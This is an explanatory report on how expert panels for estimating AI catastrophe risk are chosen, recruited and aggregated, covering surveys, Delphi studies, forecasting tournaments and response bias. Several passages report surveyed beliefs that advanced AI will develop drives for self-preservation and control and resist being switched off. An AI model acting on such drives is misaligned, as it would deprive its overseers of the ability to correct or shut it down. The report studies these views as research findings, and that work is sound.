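# Selecting and balancing expert panels for estimating AI risk

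## What an expert panel on AI risk is and why its membership matters

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or other quantities from experts when data are lacking. A study's panel is the group of people whose judgments it collects, whether once or repeatedly. Risk analysts have long used the method on subjects such as nuclear safety and terrorism, and researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2009. Researchers now ask how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, and when machines will be able to do all work as well as people. Answers vary widely between groups of experts, so the choice of panel affects the result.

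### Why experts have to guess

An actuary who models floods can check the model against records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI risk modelers have no comparable records, because the catastrophes they model have not happened and nobody has documented the near misses well.

Analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They split a reactor accident into smaller events, such as component failures and human errors, gave each a probability, and combined these into an estimate for the whole. This approach works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They cannot do this for general-purpose AI, because people use it in open-ended settings. Test scores are a poor substitute because they indicate whether a model has a capability, not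 how often someone would use it to do harm. Jackson and colleagues see elicitation partly as a way to make up for these weak measurements.

Panel membership matters mostly because, if organizers pick a lopsided or ill-informed panel, later data will probably not reveal the mistake in time to be useful. Forecasters can eventually check a flood model against a real flood, but they can't check an estimate of AI catastrophe this way unless the catastrophe happens.

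Four studies supply many of the published numbers:

- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023 from researchers who had published at leading AI venues.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the subject of Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of very accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and argue about them.
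- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, puts questions about AI to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves.
- The 2025 Delphi study, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts through three anonymous rounds of rating 24 AI risks.

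### The questions panelists answer

In the 2023 Expert Survey, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others, chosen at random, answered a version limited to the next 100 years or one limited to cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the probability for that version should be no higher than for the general one. But in the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a median of 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general one.

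Other studies ask about a death toll, but their thresholds vary enormously. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. Saeri and colleagues gave more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Another question for the Longitudinal Panel, about a "major harm event", also used a threshold of $100 billion, but with only 50 deaths as the alternative. Two experts with identical views of the future could therefore give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" if they took part in different studies.

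The third kind of question is about a date. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question includes a detailed definition of AGI, down to the cost of running the system, but unusually, a vote of the panel settles it, so membership affects both the forecast and the event being forecast.

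Small changes in question wording can matter as much as any of this. Grace and colleagues asked about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence in two ways. The pooled answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years when the question named a year and asked for the probability, but within 17 years when it named a probability and asked for the year. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of low-probability events expressed as odds. A gap between two panels may therefore come from the questions, so a clean comparison of their memberships requires asking both panels the same questions in the same words.

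### Turning many answers into one number

Most studies publish a single headline figure, commonly calculated in one of three ways. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* panelists together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result, *o*, back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*).

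Three members of Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the probability of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The median is 2% and the mean is 4.3%. The corresponding odds are 0.111, 0.0204 and 0.0081, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.0263, or a probability of 2.6%. The group published 2.6% and labelled it the "geometric mean of forecaster probabilities". The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is 2.5%, so the group seems to have pooled odds.

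The table starts from those three answers and then changes the panel.

| Panelists' answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 2% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 50%, 2%, 0.8% | 2% | 17.6% | 5.2% |
| 10%, 2%, 0.001% | 2% | 4.0% | 0.28% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 10% | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Replacing the most worried member with someone at 50% quadruples the mean and leaves the median unchanged. A very confident sceptic barely affects the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds to about a ninth of its former value, and a single answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero. The median can shift sharply when the majority changes. Two more people at 10% raise it fivefold, a larger proportional increase than in the mean or the geometric mean of odds.

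In the 2023 Expert Survey, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Because the median and mean of the same answers can differ this much, comparing one study's median with another's mean can make the studies appear to disagree when they don't.

No rule for combining estimates is best for every purpose. The median describes a typical member. The mean is the probability a reader should hold if they decide to believe one panelist picked at random. The geometric mean of odds suits very small risks because it is sensitive to the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which barely affects the mean. Another advantage is that if new evidence doubles every member's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true with the mean.

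To combine forecasts of dates, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%. Because the curve averages probabilities, a minority can shape its early part. If one respondent in ten were certain that a milestone would arrive by next year and the rest thought it impossible by then, the pooled probability of it arriving by next year would be 10%.

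### The forms a panel takes

The simplest form of expert panel is a one-off mass survey. Organizers write to hundreds or thousands of people, who answer alone and never see one another's replies. Membership affects the result only by determining whose answers are combined, which depends on who was invited and who accepted. Each round of the Expert Survey works this way, though its organizers have repeated it with largely the same questions.

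In a Delphi study, panelists also learn from each other. They give ratings and reasons, read their peers' anonymous replies, and may then revise. According to Saeri and colleagues, anonymity reduces the influence of conformity and status, and a second round of ratings removes disagreements that arose only because people read a definition differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists long schedules and expert dropout among the method's traditional weaknesses. Membership affects a Delphi study's results in two ways, because each panelist contributes both a number and arguments that may change other panelists' numbers.

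A forecasting tournament also rewards its participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. Organizers could not pay for accuracy about the year 2100 within a reasonable time, so they rewarded other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the payments gave both a reason to argue in earnest. Organizers therefore cannot rely on discussion to cancel out the effect of a panel's initial membership.

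A repeated panel surveys the same people each time. Results from two separate surveys may differ because experts changed their minds or because different experts replied. A repeated panel can distinguish these explanations as long as its members keep answering. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, then asked again nine months later. It could limit the comparison to the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves.

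Committees differ from all of these because they produce an agreed text. The best-known example on AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Saeri and colleagues cite for its catalogue of threats, from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control. A smaller example is the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts. It records "broad agreement" on one point and scepticism on another, without giving the number of experts who held each view. A determined committee member can get a sentence softened or removed, whereas the same person would have almost no effect on the median in a survey of 2,000.

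### Three purposes, and whom each one calls for

Organizers of an expert panel may want to report what a profession believes, get the most accurate estimate they can, or describe the range of views that informed people can reasonably defend. These aims are easy to confuse, and each calls for different panel members.

To report the views of a profession, organizers need a list of its members, an invitation to all of them or to a random sample, and a high response rate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reproduces a letter from their 2012–13 survey, addressed to the 100 most cited people in AI. They wrote that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they urged even those who thought the exercise futile to reply. Someone who has never thought about extinction belongs on such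 a panel as much as someone who has written a book on it, and neither needs to be skilled at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to objective truth.

An organizer who wants accuracy can ignore the make-up of the profession and look for people who tend to be right, ideally ones who make different errors, so that the errors offset. Such people are hard to identify. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. That result gives no reason to prefer either group, and it covers events a few years away at most. It is unknown whether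 skill at forecasting those events carries over to an unprecedented catastrophe decades from now.

A panel chosen only for accuracy need not have human members. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models, and so does not report what AI researchers think. Its membership rule selects the four models that score highest on an index of capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems, and they expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than human ones even when they are equally accurate.

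A panel meant to map the defensible views needs a capable advocate for every serious position, however few people hold it. Response rates and the relative sizes of the camps hardly matter. The useful output is the range of answers and the reasons behind them, most of which is lost in a single pooled number. Organizers have to decide which positions are serious enough to include, which gives them more discretion than they have when they work from a list of published authors.

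A superforecaster with no background in AI does not belong in a survey of the AI profession, but is a strong candidate for a panel that aims at accuracy. Whether they belong on a panel meant to map the debate depends on whether they can argue for some position better than anyone else there.

Some published studies serve more than one purpose. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies, but they also offer the findings as a guide to which risks deserve priority. That use depends on the beliefs being roughly right. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids part of this problem by publishing separate figures for experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers can use the expert median to see what experts think, or the superforecasters' figures if they put more trust in forecasting records. The expert median still depends on whom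 the panel counted as an expert.

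## Who counts as an expert on the future of AI

A useful panelist knows something about AI or the harm it might do, and can also turn that knowledge into sensible probabilities. Many people can do only one of these. For example, a biologist may know which step in growing a pathogen most amateurs fail at but have no idea whether an attack is 1% or 0.01% likely, while a superforecaster may be very good at estimating small probabilities but not know about that step.

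Organizers usually have to favour either technical knowledge or forecasting skill. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists for the 2025 Delphi study because distinguishing 24 kinds of AI risk takes technical knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They accept that their panel's probabilities may be less well calibrated (events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time). At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted that they could do so on very technical questions, such as how much a language model would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

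### Kinds of subject knowledge

No single profession covers the whole subject. For a biological weapon made with an AI model's help to kill millions, for example, a developer must build a model with the relevant knowledge, the model must help a person who would otherwise have failed, the weapon must work, and the authorities must fail to contain the outbreak. The probability of the catastrophe is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. A panelist who is right about two of the steps and three times too high on each of the other two will be nine times too high overall.

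The table sets out roughly what each kind of expert can contribute, though some individuals know more than one field.

| Field | Well placed to judge | Poorly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What systems can do now, and which abilities may come next | How attackers, markets and governments would respond |
| AI safety research | How a system might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and whether known safeguards would stop it | How quickly businesses will adopt AI, or how hard a given attack is to carry out |
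| Security, including biosecurity | What an attacker needs at each step, and where defences usually work | What next year's models will be able to do |
| Economics | The speed of adoption, and the effects on jobs, growth and inequality | Whether a system could escape human control |
| Policy | Whether governments and companies would act in time | Whether a technical safeguard would work |

Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that meaningful estimates require deep knowledge of a threat and a good understanding of AI, and that few people have both.

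Forecasts of AI in 2025 show that people can accurately predict how well AI will do on a test and still misjudge its wider consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had at most five years' experience in AI, with the results. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Expertise in biology may not prevent such errors either. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts drastically underestimated how much help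 models would give.

### Admission tests and their thresholds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses most of the common admission tests for one group or another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the rules:

- For conference papers, the organizers looked at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, and invited the lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest. They took 40 authors from the latest year of each conference and fewer from each earlier year, back to 2021.
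- For citations, they invited the 200 most-cited authors in AI, plus the 100 with the most citations per year among researchers who had first published within the past 12 years. Economists found through a search of the literature on technology and growth needed at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 institution.
- For employment, they chose contributors to recent models at leading developers, technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, and researchers at prominent policy institutions.
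- Peer nomination added 172 invitees. A nominee had to meet the requirements of another category, have more than 1,000 academic citations, or have more than 300 if they were a PhD student or postgraduate researcher.
- For the separate group of superforecasters, the test was a forecasting record. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran, and the others had done very well on a public forecasting site.

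The citation thresholds for nominees excluded only seven of those who enrolled, so the nominators did nearly all the selecting. Citations are also a loose measure of relevance. The search that produced the list of most-cited AI authors covered topics as far from catastrophic risk as forecasting solar radiation.

Saeri and colleagues relied much less on prominence when choosing experts. Their panelists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, safety organizations, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, as well as university posts focused on AI governance or risk. Policy documents and widely used preprints counted as contributions alongside peer-reviewed papers.

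These rules admit different people. A computer vision professor with 100,000 citations who has never worked on risk could join the Longitudinal Panel but not the Delphi study. A civil servant with two years in AI policy and no publications could join the Delphi study but probably wouldn't be invited to join the Longitudinal Panel. Neither study required its experts to have a record of accurate judgments.

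Once admitted, the Delphi panelists decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This meant that an economist, for example, didn't have to guess about weapons. But Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own specialty, which may push the estimates up.

### The dispute over machine learning authors

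The largest surveys of AI risk recruit researchers who have published machine learning papers, and critics question whether they are experts on risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that most AI researchers know one subfield, such as computer vision, and that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". On this view, experience improving image classifiers teaches a researcher nothing about whether a far more capable system would resist being switched off.

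Grace and colleagues consider AI researchers well placed to improve society's guesses about the future, though they do not present their respondents as skilled forecasters. They treat researchers' views as one source among several, including hardware trends and economic analysis. Defenders of surveying AI researchers can add that they are the best-informed large group available. Safety researchers have studied the danger more closely, but there are far fewer of them, and many may have entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

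Who counts as an expert depends largely on what the organizers ask. Machine learning researchers have a strong claim to expertise on when systems will acquire a given ability, but a weaker one on what attackers or governments would do next. Loss of control is the hardest case because it depends on the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist, and both machine learning and safety researchers can claim it as their subject.

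Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Most of the people Field invited had published papers at NeurIPS. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements.

One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

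This partly supports the critics. But 43% of respondents had also at best heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so the questions may partly measure knowledge of jargon. Some respondents evidently hold the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name, since 51% agreed with a similar claim, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

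The answers formed two clusters of belief. The "AI as controllable tool" cluster consists of the beliefs that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster consists of the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field found these clusters by correlating answers to different statements. These correlations do not show that the experts fall into two separate groups, because they could also appear if most experts held views somewhere in between.

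The survey's most quotable result is that 78% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%). However, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The 78% therefore includes many people who do not belong to the concerned camp.

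### Does knowledge cause concern?

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that concept, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

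Organizers need to know why familiarity with AI safety research is linked to greater worry about AI risk. If learning about the research makes people worried, requiring panelists to know it will produce a better-informed panel. But if it is mainly worried people who learn about the research, the same requirement will fill the panel with them and raise its risk estimates without making those estimates more accurate.

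Field leans towards the view that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. The survey included a test of this, in which each respondent read one of four short texts chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and each had spent less than five minutes on it. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to argue, and neither side's views moved much, although many participants may have already known the main arguments.

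The view that concern comes first has better support, at least for safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, and people who apply for one are probably worried already. Every average that Field reports for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them answered the questions behind those averages. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

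Those seven people could account for almost all of the correlation. If they all knew instrumental convergence well, and familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else, the correlation across the sample would still be about −0.2. The survey therefore gives little evidence about how learning about AI safety affects an ordinary machine learning researcher's concern. A better test would measure newcomers' concern before and after a course on AI safety, and compare them with similar people who took a different course.

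### Whether status predicts accuracy

Citations, prestigious employers and nominations all measure status. They are good admission tests for an accurate panel only if high-status people make better judgments.

The best-known evidence against this comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, later president of the Forecasting Research Institute. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered about two decades of forecasts by political experts, who struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. The more famous experts tended to do worse. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then recruited volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011, and called the top 2% superforecasters. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), a forecaster's mindset predicted success better than expertise did. Good forecasters treated their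 beliefs as hypotheses and changed their minds when the facts changed.

Scientists' reputations are not much more informative. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops. After brief introductions, participants privately scored how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions in their field. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, even when most of them had never met. But a person's standing had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops.

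The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Weighted by workshop size, the correlation between higher status and greater accuracy averaged 0.18, both before and after discussion. Status may therefore help a little, but it would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. After discussion, the group's average answer was usually about as good as its most respected member's answer, or better.

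Two later studies found much the same. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or type of employer among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. It found some evidence that people with at least one publication were better calibrated than those with none, which would support a low publication threshold but not a high one. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Skill with numbers and statistics moderately predicted accuracy, but education, publications and experience did not. An organizer who wanted accuracy could test for that skill directly, but none of the panels described here tested its experts for it.

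### Near-term accuracy on AI questions

The most relevant test is the September 2025 check of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Some combination of knowledge, skill and effort clearly set both groups of participants apart from the public.

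The groups differed on AI in a way that their overall scores do not show. The institute compared the groups' 2022 estimates of the probability of each of four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

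| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI benchmark results had also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations in the Longitudinal Panel's late 2025 survey.

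The tournament's experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they generally expect more of new technology. Four AI results are too few to tell which. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but on climate technology they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50.

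### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophe

In the tournament, the most accurate forecasters on near-term questions did not agree about the long term. If they had, organizers could have given their views more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Similarly, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected this later.

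Forecasting skill develops where people find out quickly whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who see the result within days. Forecasters can't get this kind of feedback on human extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also notes that tournament questions have clearly defined terms that real situations lack. A forecaster can become very good at such questions without learning to imagine an unprecedented kind of disaster.

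Short-run scores may reward forecasters for assuming that little will change. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That assumption works well in most years but would fail badly if AI caused sudden, dramatic change.

Even a long record is weak evidence of who is right about a rare event. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies a 99% chance. If ten years do pass without one, that evidence favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

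Questions about AI progress can show sooner which group forecasts better. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by about 1.1 to 1.

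## How panelists are recruited and who replies

A rule about who counts as an expert usually covers thousands of people, most of whom never join the panel. Organizers go through about six steps to get from the rule to a panel, and each step can add a bias:

- They define the population whose views they want. If they define it as conference authors, for example, most economists and policy experts drop out at once.
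- They build a sampling frame, the list of people they could invite. Coverage bias arises when the list misses part of the population, such as researchers whose employers don't let them publish.
- They send invitations. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who reply differ from those who do not.
- Some organizers also ask for referrals (snowball sampling) or let people nominate themselves. Referrals tend to bring in like-minded colleagues, and an open call attracts people who already care about the subject.
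- They screen out people who lack the qualifications or answer carelessly. This can shift the results if, say, people who dismiss the risk also rush through the questions.
- They may reweight the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the group matches the sampling frame on known traits. This corrects an imbalance in those traits, but magnifies any peculiarities of the people whose answers now count for more.

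The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the 2025 Delphi study recruited in very different ways.

| | Expert Survey (2023) | Longitudinal Panel | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom organizers approached | All authors at six AI venues | People on lists for four professions | People reached through four channels |
| Number approached | 18,459 | 4,013 | 826 tracked invitees |
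| Number who took part | 2,778 (15%) | 280 (7%) | 163 (20%) |
| Other ways in | None | Referrals | Open self-nomination |

The studies required different amounts of work, so the percentages do not show which organizers recruited best. Respondents answered the Expert Survey once, in a median of about 16 minutes. The Longitudinal Panel asks its members for 30 to 40 minutes every month, and the Delphi study had three rounds.

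### Writing to every author

For the 2022 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in the previous year. They contacted only half because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. They received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

The 2023 survey team tried to email everyone who had published at any of six venues in 2022. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. The 2,778 replies came from 15% of the working addresses, or just under 13% of the names. Authors at the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those at the original two, so adding those venues probably made little difference to the results.

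Grace writes in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that the 2016 response rate was "somewhat higher" than the later ones. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 the page still listed the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 survey has the latest full participation data.

To attract people regardless of their opinions, the organizers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They also tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the organizers offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Reminders also increase replies. In 2022, 8% or 9% of recipients replied at first, depending on the version of the invitation, and about 17% had replied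 after several reminders.

Recipients could still have guessed that the survey asked about extinction, because the invitation included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, whose findings on extinction had received wide publicity. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, using combinations of Oxford, AI Impacts and two institutes known for work on existential risk, or no logo. Response rates barely changed, but Grace was varying other parts of the invitation at the same time and does not consider this a careful experiment.

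After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps probably had little effect on the headline risk estimate. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, academics and industry researchers both gave a median extinction probability of 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave a higher median than those whose first degree was from North America or Europe, so the shortage of replies from Asia may have made the published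 figure slightly too low.

### How wrong could a 15% response make the result?

A person's job and location are poor predictors of their views on extinction, and the organizers could not look up the views of people who never replied. The safest calculation therefore assumes nothing about those views.

Suppose 15% of invitees reply, and 40% of those give at least a 10% chance of extinction. (The real share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.) These respondents make up 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%, of all invitees. If none of the 85% who didn't reply would have given such a high probability, the share among all invitees stays at 6%. If all of them would have, it is 6% + 85%, or 91%. Without further assumptions, the share could be anywhere in that range.

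If a fraction *r* of invitees reply and a fraction *p* of those are concerned, the share of all invitees who are concerned is between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, however many people the organizers invite. At a 15% response rate, the range is 85 percentage points wide whether the survey invites 18,000 researchers or 18 million. If more than half of the invitees don't reply, the median estimate for the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

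Grace uses similar reasoning to show that people who quit partway could not have changed the 2023 result. About 5% of respondents left before the end, and at most about 5% of the rest skipped the later extinction question. Even if all of them were the least worried respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This argument depends on few people quitting. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished, so the same worst case would put the true median as low as the 31st percentile. The argument also does not cover the 85% of invitees who never started.

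### The dispute over the response rate

Critics of the Expert Survey worry that researchers who fear AI are more willing to answer questions about its future, which would inflate the estimates. Murphy and colleagues complain more broadly that organizers of earlier AI expert surveys often collected demographic data but did not use it to reweight the results, even though in several cases they found it was related to respondents' outlook. In Bostrom and Müller's survey, for example, experts in theoretical AI were more likely both to reply and to be worried.

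Grace first answers that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but rates tend to fall as invitation lists grow, and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 was about 10%. Response rates in other surveys of AI researchers vary widely. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 of 2,652 invitees took part (20%) and a 2022 survey in which 327 of 6,323 computational linguists did (5%). A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025, had a 4% response rate.

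This comparison shows that the organizers did a competent job, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. The bias equals the non-response rate (1 − *r*) multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents. At a 15% response rate, if 40% of respondents and 30% of non-respondents are concerned, the survey overstates the share who are concerned by 8.5 percentage points. At an 80% response rate, the same difference would cause an error of only 2 points. The dispute is therefore about how much non-respondents differ from respondents.

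If concerned researchers were, for example, twice as likely to reply as others, the odds that a respondent is concerned would be twice the odds that an invitee is. The table applies this calculation to a survey in which 40% of respondents are concerned.

| Concerned researchers' response rate, relative to others' | Share of all invitees who are concerned |
|---|---|
| Half | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
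| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |

The worst-case bounds require far more extreme differences in response rates. The true share of concerned researchers could be 6% only if all of them replied and fewer than one in ten of the others did. It could be 91% only if every unconcerned researcher replied and about 7% of the concerned ones did.

The comparison of respondents with non-respondents is one of several pieces of evidence that make such extremes implausible. A ratio of 2 would be about as large as the widest gap Grace and colleagues measured, which was between industry researchers and everyone else. This is only a rough guide, because concern about AI could affect people's willingness to reply more than their job does.

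The second is what people did after they opened the survey. If unconcerned researchers were avoiding questions about risk, many should have left once they saw some. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, and they could have seen only the first three pages. If all 492 were unconcerned, adding them to the 2,778 respondents would lower the concerned share from 40% to 34%.

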